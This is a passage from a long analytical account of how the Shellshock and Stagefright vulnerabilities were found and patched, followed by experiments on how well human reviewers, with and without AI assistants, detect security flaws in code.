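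*Shellshock* (Wheeler, 2014) lists other routes of attack, including restricted remote logins and the software that fetches a computer's network settings. Debian and Ubuntu were less exposed than Red Hat's systems because they had switched to a smaller shell for background tasks, mainly to save time and memory. Attackers soon used Shellshock to build a network of hijacked machines, which scanned and attacked systems at the internet company Akamai and the US Department of Defense.

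### Twenty-five years in the code

Brian Fox, then Bash's lead developer, added function export on 5 August 1989 and released it in version 1.03 on 1 September. Wheeler takes the 1989 date from an old change log that Eric Kobrin of Akamai tracked down. Many early reports gave a later date; *Bash gets shellshocked* (Edge, 2014) put it at around 1992. Fox explained the `() {` rule in a public post a week after the release, but the manual mentioned only that Bash could export functions, not how. Wheeler thinks somebody would have noticed the danger much sooner if the manual had described the mechanism.

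The flaw was in Bash for twenty-five years, but reviewers had less time than that to catch it. The web did not exist in 1989, and anyone who could set a program's environment variables could usually control the program anyway, for instance by changing `PATH`, which determines where it looks for commands. CGI later gave strangers control over the contents of some variables, though not their names. The Bash code had not changed, but it was no longer safe to assume that anyone who could set a variable's contents could already control the program. A reviewer of Fox's original change could hardly have foreseen that.

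Some programmers had noticed part of the problem. In an answer on Unix & Linux Stack Exchange, Chazelas pointed out that sudo, a tool for running commands with another user's privileges, already removed any variable whose value began with `()`. Bash ignored exported functions when it ran with raised privileges. He believed that a researcher looking for vulnerabilities in Bash would probably have found this one. Researchers had concentrated on badly written shell scripts and taken the program that ran them for granted.

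Zalewski (2014) gave much the same explanation in *Healing the bash fork*. He thought a manual audit or a fuzzer would have had a good chance of finding the flaw, but wrote, "With no convincing reason to study or test the code, nobody did." Bash had a single maintainer, Chet Ramey, and there is no sign that security experts had studied the import code before September 2014. The original Shellshock flaw is therefore weak evidence that expert readers miss flaws.

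Chazelas, who was not a professional security researcher, did not read the code either. In July 2014 he had found another flaw involving environment variables, in the GNU C library, which most Linux programs use. On the morning of 12 September he connected that flaw with function export, which he knew a little about, and wondered how Bash might have implemented the feature. Chazelas (2014), in *Stéphane Chazelas*, recalled suspecting "the very simplest way, in which case that was a big security hole".

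### Twelve days of private work on a patch

Chazelas reported the flaw that afternoon to Ramey and to the security teams of several Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users. According to *Shellshock timeline* (Chazelas, 2014), Ramey sent a first patch a little over five hours later, but it was easy to bypass. The group went through several more versions, and by the end of 16 September Ramey had final patches for every Bash release back to 3.0. They kept the flaw secret until 24 September so that distributions could prepare their updates.

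The final patch made Bash stop at the end of the function definition and ignore anything after it. Bash still parsed the definition, regardless of the variable's name or who had written its contents. The patch was therefore safe only if parsing a hostile function definition could never do harm. That was a risky assumption, because the parser handled a full programming language and was written in C by people who had not expected hostile input.

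Two weeks after the release, Zalewski (2014) supposed in *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond* that nobody in the private group had realised this. Chazelas (2014) corrected him there the next day, saying that Florian Weimer of Red Hat had proposed ways of shielding the parser within a day of the report. Others objected that such a change might break existing scripts, would take a long time to do properly and was too radical for a patch release. Everyone was also worried about a leak, partly because Chazelas had put demonstration code in the subject line of an email to a large group. Somebody reviewed part of the parser and found no compelling reason to think the simple patch was not enough. The group decided to fix the obvious error first and strengthen the design later, which Chazelas called "a rushed bad decision".

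The failure was therefore mostly one of judgment, because an expert had identified the right risk and his colleagues put off dealing with it. But code review also failed. Unlike the unknown readers of the Heartbleed code, these reviewers knew that the parser was exposed and were looking for flaws in it, although Chazelas does not say how many reviewers there were or how long they spent.

Weimer (2014) repeated his worry in public two and a half hours after the announcement, warning in *CVE-2014-6271* that the patched Bash still exposed its parser to the network and that another bug there could be critical. Tavis Ormandy of Google posted another parser bug about seven hours after the announcement.

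### Six flaws, and who found them

The table lists the six flaws in order of discovery, which the CVE numbers do not follow.

| Flaw | Found by | How | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2014-6271 | Chazelas | Reasoning about the feature | Bash ran commands placed after a function definition |
| CVE-2014-7169 | Ormandy | Examining the patched Bash | The parser read on into the command Bash was about to run |
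| CVE-2014-7186 | Weimer; Todd Sabin independently | Red Hat's internal analysis | More than ten pending redirections overflowed a fixed array |
| CVE-2014-7187 | Weimer; perhaps Sabin too | Red Hat's internal analysis | A limit on nested loops was wrong by one |
| CVE-2014-6277 | Zalewski | AFL | Bash used a memory address that it had never set |
| CVE-2014-6278 | Zalewski | AFL | Bash again ran commands placed after a function definition |

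Ormandy's flaw involved redirection, the feature that sends a command's output to a file. If the variable's text ended just before the file name, the parser took the name from the next word of the trusted command that Bash had been asked to run. This let an attacker create a file with an unexpected name and garble the command. According to Zalewski (2014), in *CVE-2014-6271*, he and Ormandy tried and failed to turn this into something more serious, but he took the flaw as a sign that the parser was fragile.

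The next two were memory errors with little practical effect. Univention (2014), a Linux supplier, credits Sabin with reporting both independently of Red Hat, while other accounts credit him only with reporting the array overflow. The loop error took 129 nested loops to trigger and showed up only under a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer.

### One seed and one processor core

While the others examined the parser, Zalewski fuzzed it with AFL. His minimal harness put each input from AFL in an environment variable and started Bash. His seed was one short, valid function whose body defined a second function and redirected output to a file. Zalewski (2014), in *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)*, says that he used AFL without modifications and ran it for "a couple of hours" on one processor core. The whole run may have taken somewhat longer, since AFL needed a few hours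 to find the first new flaw and a few more to find the second.

AFL had no description of the shell language, but it built about 1,000 distinct test cases from the single seed, many with syntax that the seed lacked. It also in effect preserved the opening `() {`, because a value without those characters never reached the function parser and so produced nothing new for AFL to keep.

For the first few hours, AFL kept hitting two known flaws, Ormandy's and the overflowing array. Zalewski reported that it found three of the four flaws already public, but he did not name the third. It was probably the original Shellshock flaw. The only other candidate is the loop error, which AFL would have had trouble reaching from so small a seed and which rarely shows up without a memory checker. This inference holds only if he ran AFL on an unpatched Bash at some point.

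Zalewski treated a crash, a newly created file, or Bash starting another program as a sign of failure. The last two matter because command injection does not corrupt memory, so neither AFL's usual checks nor AddressSanitizer would have caught it.

The first new flaw, CVE-2014-6277, caused a crash. A shell script can include a block of text as input for a command, followed by a marker word to show where the text ends. In some function definitions, Bash created the record for such a block without filling in the address of the marker word. It later used whatever value was left in that part of memory as the address and tried to copy the word from there. On many Linux systems, an attacker could control the leftover value.

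Turning this into an attack took more ingenuity. Bash measured the word, reserved enough memory for it, and then copied it. If the false address pointed into memory that Bash was using for its own temporary data, the "word" could grow between the measuring and the copying. Zalewski demonstrated this with a small program that reserved 2 bytes and then copied 28 into them. Some builds of Bash filled new memory with a fixed value, which made an attack much harder, but many Linux distributions had that protection switched off.

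CVE-2014-6278 was simpler and more serious. A particular nesting of substitutions, expressions that the shell replaces with their results, made the parser stop partway through a redirection without properly resetting its state. Bash then ran the text that followed as a command. Zalewski said he was not entirely sure why. An attacker could again put commands in a web request and have the server run them, even if it had the official patches of 24 and 26 September. This flaw may have been much newer than the original, because his example worked only on versions 4.2 and 4.3 and he suspected that a change made a few years earlier had introduced it.

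These results settled the argument over whether the first patch was adequate. Zalewski (2014) explained in *More parser odities* that there had been no conclusive evidence against the patch until then, because a one-line change had fixed Ormandy's flaw. The private group had finished the first patch a week before releasing it. AFL was already public, and a run like Zalewski's could have been completed many times in that week.

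Zalewski's objection to Böck's later Heartbleed experiment was that people tune a test towards a bug they already know. That objection applies less here because he did not know of either new flaw. However, Chazelas had shown that the contents of environment variables reached the parser, and Zalewski used that knowledge in both the harness and the seed. A fuzzer that filled variables with random bytes would produce the opening `() {` about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A fuzzer that supplied Bash with ordinary scripts might have found some of the same parser errors, but nobody would have considered them serious, because anyone who can give Bash a script to run can already make it do anything.

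### Keeping strangers' text away from the parser

Weimer published his own patch on 25 September, the day after the announcement and before Zalewski reported his findings. It made Bash look for functions only in variables whose names began with `BASH_FUNC_` and ended with `()`, but it didn't fix the parser's mistakes. A visitor to a website can put any text in `HTTP_COOKIE` but cannot change the variable's name, so the text never reaches the parser.

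Zalewski had suggested a prefix, and Eric Blake, also of Red Hat, had suggested a suffix. In *Issues with exported functions*, Blake (2014) argued that a prefix alone was not enough because an ordinary variable could have a matching name. The suffix had to contain characters that Bash does not allow in ordinary variable names. The official version kept the prefix and changed the suffix to `%%`.

Red Hat had shipped Weimer's patch to customers by early on 26 September. Later that day Ramey released an official patch that fixed only Ormandy's flaw, and Wheeler complained on the Bash mailing list that fixing one parsing error after another was "whack-a-mole". Ramey accepted the new approach on 27 September. He wrote in *CVE-2014-6271* (Ramey, 2014) that he had "no problems worth mentioning" with it, and he released it that night as patch 27. Edge attributes the change to the additional parser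 flaws, though Wheeler, Blake and others had also been pressing for it.

The earlier patches would have worked only if the parser had no other dangerous errors, which nobody could establish for a program of roughly 100,000 lines of C. Weimer's patch required only that attackers could not choose variable names, a much simpler condition. On 1 October, Böck (2014) showed in *more bash parser bugs (CVE-2014-6277, CVE-2014-6278)* that he could still trigger both of Zalewski's flaws in a fully patched Bash, but only by giving Bash the faulty code directly or using one of the reserved names. He judged that attackers probably could not exploit either flaw.

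That same day Kobrin found another parser error, but it too required control over the variable's name (Kobrin 2014, *More parser odities*). Alexander Peslyak, who writes as Solar Designer, pointed out that even the fix for the original flaw hardly mattered any more. He thought it a pity that the relatively unimportant fixes had CVE numbers while the only important one had none (Solar Designer 2014, *More parser odities*). Ramey fixed the remaining known errors in three more patches by 5 October, though by then they were no longer vulnerabilities.

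Safer designs had existed for years. The shell rc used the prefix `fn_` for a similar feature, and the developers of another shell, ksh, had deliberately left function imports out. NetBSD and FreeBSD now turned the feature off by default. Weimer kept it because people used it, particularly in test suites. Chazelas accepted that Weimer's patch solved the security problem, but he disliked that it restricted which functions people could export and that some other shells did not pass on variables with the unusual names it used. He would have preferred putting all exported functions into one variable with a fixed name. This would also have kept untrusted text away from the parser, but it would have taken longer than the embargo allowed.

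Machines without the fix remain unprotected. On 2 October 2025, eleven years after Zalewski published the details, CISA added CVE-2014-6278 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit (GCVE, 2026).

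## How the Stagefright flaws in Android were found

Joshua Drake, a researcher at the mobile security company Zimperium, found the Stagefright flaws by fuzzing Android's media code and reading it at the same time. He published ten serious flaws in the summer of 2015. He found about half of them with the fuzzer AFL and the rest by reading the code around minor crashes. However, three of the flaws he found by reading were almost certainly ones that an Intel team had already found by fuzzing and Google had failed to fix.

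### Files that the phone opened by itself

Stagefright, or libstagefright, was the C++ library that handled video and audio on Android. It also extracted details such as a video's dimensions and made thumbnails, so it often ran on files the user hadn't played. In *Stagefright*, his slides for the Black Hat security conference, Drake (2015) counted at least eleven ways for a file to reach the library, including web pages, downloads, email, Bluetooth and memory cards. Rotating the screen could also make the library process a file again.

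The most alarming way to exploit the flaws was a multimedia text message (MMS). Google's Hangouts and Messenger apps passed an attached video to the library while preparing the notification, before the user had seen anything. An attacker needed only the phone's number, and a successful attack could delete the message or suppress the notification. Avraham, Drake and Bassen (2015), in *Experts Found a Unicorn in the Heart of Android*, estimated that the flaws affected 95% of Android devices, or 950 million.

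The library ran inside a background process called mediaserver, which had unusually wide permissions. On all 51 devices that Drake surveyed, mediaserver could use the camera, microphone, Bluetooth and internet connection, and on 27 it also belonged to the powerful "system" group. Android restarted mediaserver automatically after a crash, so an attacker who had to guess a memory address could keep trying. Mark Brand of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, wrote an attack that worked this way. The attack took between 30 seconds and an hour, according to Isosceles' *The Legacy of Stagefright*, an article by Brand's former colleague Ben Hawkes.

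### A multiplication that gives too small a result

Most of the flaws were integer overflows. Mediaserver was a 32-bit program, and the largest number that fits in 32 bits is 4,294,967,295. If a 32-bit calculation gives a larger result, the processor keeps only the lowest 32 bits. For a result slightly too large, this is the same as subtracting 4,294,967,296.

An MP4 video consists of chunks, each with a length and a four-letter type. The `stts` chunk contains a table of timing information and states how many entries the table has. Each entry consists of two four-byte numbers, and the library reserved memory for them with this line:

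`mTimeToSample = new uint32_t[mTimeToSampleCount * 2];`

The block therefore needs 8 bytes per entry. Suppose an attacker takes a valid file with one entry and changes the stored count to 536,870,913. The table now needs 4,294,967,304 bytes, which is 8 more than 4,294,967,296, so the library reserves only 8 bytes. The stored count is still 536,870,913, and any code that uses it to loop through the table runs past the end of the block after the first entry.

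In binary, 1 and 536,870,913 differ by a single bit. Multiplying a 32-bit number by 8 discards its top three bits, so flipping any of those bits in the count leaves the block size unchanged. A fuzzer that flips bits at random can produce this overflow without knowledge of the MP4 format. To find it by reading the line, a person has to remember that the count comes from the file and ask what happens if it is very large.

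### Crash reports and a repair that did nothing

Few experts seem to have studied this code before Drake did. Hawkes, whose article Drake reviewed, describes the MP4 code as "sketchy and undertested". He adds that almost nothing on Android was being fuzzed in 2015, and that its small security team was busy with the malicious apps and lock-screen bypasses that came in every day. Zimperium's chairman, Zuk Avraham, told Threatpost that Stagefright was "a library that was written very badly", although his company had an interest in making it sound bad. The Stagefright flaws are therefore poor evidence that expert reviewers miss bugs.

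There had been several earlier warnings. Drake chose the Stagefright library partly because people were reporting mediaserver crashes on Reddit and in Android's public bug tracker. Security researcher Charlie Miller had crashed mediaserver with a fuzzer in 2008, though Android then used a different media engine, OpenCORE. A group in Singapore later found several bugs by fuzzing mobile devices, but Drake could not tell whether anyone had fixed them.

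Alexandru Blanda and his team at Intel had fuzzed Stagefright with a tool called *MFFA*. It corrupted media files while keeping their structure valid, sent them to a set of Android devices and decoded them with Stagefright's own command-line program. It then reran each file that caused a crash and kept it only if the program crashed at an instruction where no earlier file had crashed it. Drake writes that Intel reported "tons of things", of which seven counted as security issues and only three had led to fixes in Android's public source code. Those three were integer overflows in the code for tables such as `stts`.

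Google's repair, dated 28 July 2014, added a check before the library reserved the memory. It began by calculating how many bytes the table would need:

`uint64_t allocSize = mTimeToSampleCount * 2 * sizeof(uint32_t);`

The library was then meant to reject the file if `allocSize` was larger than `SIZE_MAX`, which is 4,294,967,295 on a 32-bit system. The programmer made `allocSize` a 64-bit variable to hold products above that limit. But the numbers being multiplied are all 32-bit, so C++ does the multiplication in 32 bits and converts only the result. In the example above, the product has already shrunk to 8 before the program stores it. A 32-bit result can never be larger than `SIZE_MAX`, so the check never rejected any file. Converting the count to 64 bits before multiplying would have fixed the check.

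Drake quotes a guide by the programmer Felix von Leitner that calls this "a typical mistake of inexperienced C hackers". Android 5.0 shipped with the useless check. The original flaw was still there, so running Intel's crashing files on the patched library would presumably have exposed the problem.

### Reading around the crashes

Drake focused on MP4 because its parser had the most lines of code and handled related formats. He used a debugger to find the function that processes each chunk, then wrote a basic "dumb" fuzzer. The seed was a 25-kilobyte video that another researcher, Amir Etemadieh, had made to be as small as possible. The fuzzer ran on real Android devices for about a week and produced roughly 6,200 crashes, but these came from only about 20 distinct bugs, none very interesting.

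Drake read the code while the fuzzer ran. Whenever it found a crash, he also read the surrounding lines and found about five memory corruptions there, which became CVE-2015-1538 and CVE-2015-1539. Hawkes writes that Drake used the crashes to find fragile parts of the code, which he then audited line by line.

Combining fuzzing with reading code was productive, but it is hard to say how much the crashes helped. Drake had already chosen the MP4 parser and found its main function, so he might have read the same lines anyway. Fuzzing for a week on slow devices with one small seed file was also a weak test of what a fuzzer could find alone.

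Only about two of the five flaws Drake found by reading the code were new. His slides use the other three to illustrate the failed repair of 2014, so Intel's fuzzer had almost certainly found them first. Drake's reading showed that the repair for those three did not work, but a fuzzer could have shown this too, if anyone had run one on the repaired code.

For his second attempt, Drake switched to AFL, with a harness that let him test Stagefright on powerful hardware. This setup ran about 3,200 tests a second, while a log in Blanda's slides shows Intel's taking four or five seconds per file. Drake continued for about three weeks, long enough for some 5.8 billion tests without interruption, but he paused AFL from time to time to sort the crashes and fix the bugs behind them. He tried it with and without AddressSanitizer, and with and without a dictionary, which is a list of useful strings for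 AFL to insert into files.

AFL found five more critical flaws and many crashes that were less serious. One of the five flaws appears to have been a buffer over-read, the kind of error behind Heartbleed. Drake changed both the fuzzer and the testing speed between the two attempts, so we can't tell from his results how much of the improvement came from AFL's use of coverage.

### Four lines that several people checked

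Drake sent Google a patch with each report, and Google applied the patches to its internal code within days. One patch, which concerned the `tx3g` chunk, was wrong. This chunk holds data for timed text such as subtitles. If a track contains two of these chunks, the library joins their contents. It reserves a block of `size + chunk_size` bytes, where `size` is the length of the old data and `chunk_size` is the stated length of the new data. It then copies the old data into the block and reads the new data from the file into the space after it.

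An attacker could make this addition overflow, so Drake's four-line patch told the library to reject the file if the following was true:

`SIZE_MAX - chunk_size <= size`

This check correctly tests whether the new data leaves enough room for the old if all three numbers have the same width. But on 32-bit Android, `chunk_size` had 64 bits and the other two had 32. Brand demonstrated the result with a file whose first `tx3g` chunk left 24 bytes of data and whose second had a stated length of 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest 64-bit number. The subtraction should give a negative number, but these numbers cannot be negative, so it wraps round to 4,294,967,296, which is more than 24, and the file passes the check. The addition then wraps round to 23. The library reserves 23 bytes, copies 24 into them, and then writes data from the file past the end of the block.

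Jordan Gruskovnjak of the security company Exodus Intelligence suspected that the patch was faulty. He built an MP4 file to get around it, and Vice reported that the file caused a crash. Exodus told Google on 7 August 2015, two days after Google had begun sending the patch to its Nexus devices. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero also noticed the mistake. Google gave the new flaw the number CVE-2015-3864, but SecurityWeek's *Android Stagefright Vulnerability Not Patched Properly by Google* reported that the company was still distributing the faulty patch on 13 August. Nexus devices got a corrected patch in September.

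This patch is better evidence about human review than the original flaws are, because people certainly examined it. Drake, an expert on this parser, wrote it to stop an overflow, and Google accepted it within 48 hours. The mistake depended on the width of a variable, which isn't visible in the new lines. But outside experts found the mistake within days of the release, apparently by examining the patch, so review by more people did work. That was too late for devices that had already received the update, as with the first Bash patch.

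In Android 7, Google added a protection that did not depend on programmers getting every check right. It compiled the media code with a sanitizer that stops the program when a calculation overflows. Google's *Hardening the media stack* (2016) explains that this turns the `tx3g` flaw into a harmless crash even if the faulty check lets the file through. The media team first had to find the many overflows that were not dangerous and fix them or mark them as safe, because the sanitizer would have stopped the program for those too. Google also split mediaserver into several processes, so the code reading untrusted files no longer had access to the camera, microphone or internet.

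### After the code "fuzzed clean"

Drake wrote in his slides about his three weeks with AFL, "The code fuzzed clean at the end," meaning that the fuzzer had stopped finding new crashes. Hawkes describes such a parser as "arguably (and many people do argue) a bit more secure" than before.

The result applied to the MP4 code that Drake's harness reached, with his own fixes in place. Those fixes presumably included the faulty `tx3g` patch, because he repaired bugs as AFL found them. If so, fuzzing found no bugs in code that still contained an exploitable flaw. One possible explanation is that Drake built his harness for a 64-bit computer. All three numbers in the check would then have had 64 bits, making the check correct, and AFL could never have found the flaw that existed on 32-bit phones.

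Researchers soon found many more flaws in the library. In its October 2015 security bulletin, Google (2015) listed 15 critical CVEs in libstagefright, one of which covered 14 bugs that Google had found itself. Thirteen of the others were reported between 31 July and 21 August, within four weeks of Zimperium's announcement on 27 July. The researchers credited with them came from at least eight organisations, including Trend Micro, Baidu, Alibaba and Exodus. This burst of reports resembles the one that followed Heartbleed in OpenSSL, and suggests that the flaws had gone unnoticed because few people had looked for them.

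The bulletin doesn't describe how the flaws were found, so we can't tell from it whether reading the code or fuzzing found more of them. It also doesn't give the number of flaws in the MP4 code that Drake had fuzzed. At least one flaw outside his list, CVE-2015-3832, involved MP4 files, and Intel's comparatively slow fuzzer found it.

On 1 October Zimperium announced two more flaws under the name "Stagefright 2.0". Avraham, Drake and Bassen attribute the discovery to Drake's continued research into how Android processes media. One flaw had been in libutils, a general-purpose library, since the first version of Android in 2008. The other, in libstagefright since Android 5.0, was an unsafe call to libutils that let an MP3 or MP4 file trigger the older flaw. Zimperium considered it impossible to check every other program that might use libutils in the same way.

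In the year to July 2016, Google patched 115 vulnerabilities related to mediaserver. *Stagefright Poses Serious Risks 1 Year After It First Surfaced* (Kerner, 2016) gives Drake's breakdown: 49 in libstagefright, 35 in a related library called libmedia and 31 in libraries that libstagefright uses. Drake had expected the clean-up to be a large job, but told Kerner, "I didn't expect it to be ongoing a year later." He thought Google's payments to people who reported flaws had helped uncover many of the vulnerabilities.

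According to Hawkes, by 2023 Google was fuzzing essentially all the media formats that Android itself supported, and he declared the Stagefright era over. But phone makers also add their own decoders. During a one-week team event described in Project Zero (2026), a researcher reviewing one of these, Dolby's audio decoder, found a serious memory error, CVE-2025-54957, in less than two days. Silvanovich, posting as natashenka, explained that an attacker could reach it without any action by the user because phones automatically transcribed incoming audio messages.

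## Experiments on how well people find security flaws in code

To measure how often reviewers miss security flaws, researchers need code whose flaws they already know and a count of everyone who read it. They cannot estimate this rate from well-known cases such as Heartbleed, the Bash flaws and Stagefright, because nearly all of those cases are misses. When a reviewer catches a mistake before release, the programmer corrects it and nobody writes about it.

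For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so they may have found more partly because they were quicker to report anything suspicious.

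### A textbook flaw and a missing check

Reviewers find some flaws much more often than others. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested this online with 146 people, of whom 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers told participants that they wanted to improve code review and did not mention security.

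Eighty people received a version with an SQL injection flaw. The program built a database query by placing an employee number supplied by the user between two quotation marks. An attacker who includes a quotation mark in the "number" can end the quoted text early and add conditions to the query. The other 66 received a version that never checked whether an amount was within sensible limits, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative number. SQL injection is a textbook example of a security flaw. The second flaw is closer to Heartbleed, since the program uses a number from an outsider without checking it.

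In the first group, 52 of the 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of the 66 in the second group (21%) found the missing check. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug in both versions, which 49% of the first group and 56% of the second found, so carelessness does not explain the difference.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. On this second look, 13 of the remaining 28 people in the SQL injection group found it, but only 7 of the remaining 52 in the other group did. Eight people in the second group said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. In all, 60 of the 146 participants never found the vulnerability. If these figures are any guide, most reviewers would also have overlooked the missing length check that Stephen Henson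 failed to notice in OpenSSL's heartbeat code.

### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

In a second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) gave 150 participants the same 160 lines of Java to review but varied the instructions. The code registered users for a web service and had two vulnerabilities. If a database error occurred, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated scrambling method that attackers can defeat by rapid guessing.

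| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| A request to look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The request and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The request and a 7-item checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across both flaws, reviewers found 12% without the request and 54% with it, which is between four and five times as many. That is a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions. The paper's abstract gives the increase in probability as eightfold, but that figure is an odds ratio.

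Reviewers who had not been asked to consider security often said they had concentrated on other things, such as structure and readability. Three thought that finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021), in *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, found the same habit among freelancers reviewing code that stored passwords. The freelancers said they felt responsible for security, but almost half wanted to release the insecure code. Here too, prompting reviewers about security made a significant difference.

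Adding a checklist to the request did not measurably improve detection, even though both checklists contained items that pointed to the two flaws. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the review checklist that Wheeler proposed after Heartbleed. A checklist can remind people of what they know, but many of those who missed the MD5 flaw did not know that MD5 was weak. One had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice.

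The time reviewers spent fits this explanation. Those who took longer and had fewer interruptions were more likely to notice the logged password, which anyone can recognise as a problem after reading the line carefully. Extra time made no clear difference to whether they noticed MD5. Years of professional experience did not significantly help reviewers find either flaw.

### From 160 lines to a real audit

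These experiments probably make some parts of finding flaws too easy. Participants had all the relevant code on one page, unlike someone auditing a library as large as OpenSSL. Those asked to look for security flaws could also guess that there was something to find. In daily work most changes contain no vulnerability, and the effect of a standing instruction to look for them may fade.

Other features of the design make the task harder or lower the effort people put in. The participants were volunteers from web forums, mailing lists and social media who had never seen the code before, and the reward for finishing was a five-dollar donation to charity. Of the 522 people who opened the link to the 2022 experiment, 357 left before the end. A maintainer who knows a program well and will have to deal with its mistakes might do better.

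Above all, few of the participants were specialist auditors. Two security engineers, with five and two years of experience, tested the 2022 material beforehand, and each found both flaws before reading the checklist. Two people are too few to establish a rate, but their success suggests that the 46% and 61% figures may not apply to someone like Neel Mehta, who found Heartbleed in a line-by-line audit. No experiment described here gave specialists several weeks with a large program that contained known flaws.

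The planted flaws also differed in kind from the famous ones. Both experiments used Java, which checks array bounds automatically, so neither tested whether reviewers notice a buffer over-read or overflow. The best evidence on those comes from real reviews of the Chromium browser, which is written largely in C++. Di Biase and others found that its reviewers tended to miss buffer overflows and other C++-specific problems, and that only about 1% of their comments concerned security.

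### What five reviewers miss

Adding reviewers is the obvious way to catch flaws that a single reviewer often misses. If each reviewer finds a given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others, then five reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. When *p* is one half, they miss 1 flaw in 32, or about 3%.

But *p* varies from flaw to flaw. In a program with equal numbers of the two flaws from the 2021 experiment, a single reviewer would find 43% of them on average. Five reviewers would miss about 0.5% of the SQL injections (0.35⁵) and 30% of the missing checks (0.788⁵), or 15% of all the flaws. If all the flaws were equally hard to find, five reviewers would miss only 6% (0.57⁵).

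| Number of reviewers | Predicted misses if all flaws were equally hard | SQL injections missed | Missing checks missed | All flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 79% | 57% |
| 5 | 6% | 0.5% | 30% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 9% | 5% |

When flaws differ in difficulty, the simple formula always overestimates how many a team will find, and the error grows with the size of the team because additional reviewers mostly find the easy flaws again. This imaginary project needs three reviewers for a 95% chance of catching an SQL injection, but thirteen for the same chance of catching a missing check.

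People on the same team often share instructions, training and assumptions, so a team is more likely to miss a flaw than the calculation so far implies. That calculation assumed that, for any one flaw, reviewers succeed or fail independently. Suppose half of all teams ask their reviewers to look for security flaws. By the 2022 figures for the logged password, the average reviewer then has a 25% chance of finding the flaw, and five independent reviewers would all miss it 24% of the time. But everyone on a team gets the same instructions. Five reviewers who are asked all miss the flaw 4% of the time, and five who are not asked all miss it 86% of the time, so on average a team misses it 45% of the time.

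The 86% figure depends on a detection rate of 3%, which comes from one success among 33 people. If the true rate were 15%, teams would miss the flaw 24% of the time, against 16% for independent reviewers. Braz and colleagues tested individuals, not teams, so these figures are calculations from their data, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact numbers. In the extreme case, nobody on the team knows that MD5 is weak, and adding more reviewers from the team does not help.

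A group gains most from extra members when they look in different places. In 2025, Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten security professionals to search a university network of about 8,000 machines for weaknesses (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*). Together they found 49 valid vulnerabilities, but no individual found more than 13. Most participants found the same two, but most of the others were found by only one or two people.

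The ten people attacked a live network rather than reviewing code, and nobody knew beforehand how many vulnerabilities it had. The number that all ten missed is therefore unknown, but it was probably not small. Only one or two people found most of the vulnerabilities that were discovered, so an eleventh person would likely have found more.

### Reviewers with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can supply knowledge that a reviewer lacks, but it can also lead every reviewer to miss the same problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) compared 72 reviews by 29 developers. The researchers had planted 48 problems in twelve small Java and Python programs. These were general quality problems, including logic errors, not specifically security flaws. A third of the reviews started without an earlier review to work from, a third started from a review by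 GPT-4, and a third started from a list of all the planted problems that the researchers passed off as an AI's work.

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and added few of the planted problems it had missed. They also focused on less of the code. Across 24 reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, while the developers working alone commented on 484.

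Starting from the AI's comments did not change the detection rate of individual reviewers. It could make a team less effective, though, because reviewers who all start from the same list work less independently. Tufano and colleagues suggest that companies show reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would find more. The reviews that started from the complete list give some idea of how a better model would affect the results. Developers usually kept everything on the list and so reported 100% of the planted problems, but they saved no time because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The experiment did not test a very good but incomplete list, which is what reviewers with a strong model are likely to have.

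Later studies have produced mixed results, partly because they measured different tasks. *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (2024) reports that, in a test with 22 professional developers, an assistant for detecting vulnerabilities doubled accuracy and halved the time taken compared with a control group. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) describes a larger experiment on reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Each of 48 participants, half of them self-described experts, solved one puzzle with AI help and one without. With AI help, novices' rate of understanding roughly doubled, matching the experts', but experts gained little, and the AI's false statements sometimes did harm. If that pattern carries over to code review, AI help would raise the scores of people like Braz's volunteers much more than those of specialist auditors.

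*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) compared two versions of a tool that explains possible vulnerabilities, with 24 people using both. Participants proposed better fixes with the newer version, which showed a trail of evidence through the code. The experiment could not establish whether it also helped them tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms. In interviews, participants said they trusted their own reading of the code and valued the trail because it took them to the right place quickly.

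*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 sessions in which developers worked with AI coding assistants. Only two developers caught security problems that the assistant had not mentioned. One immediately noticed that the new code let any user change anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were any more security concerns and learned about denial-of-service attacks, which the developer had not considered. The other twelve either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

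## How long flaws survive across many projects

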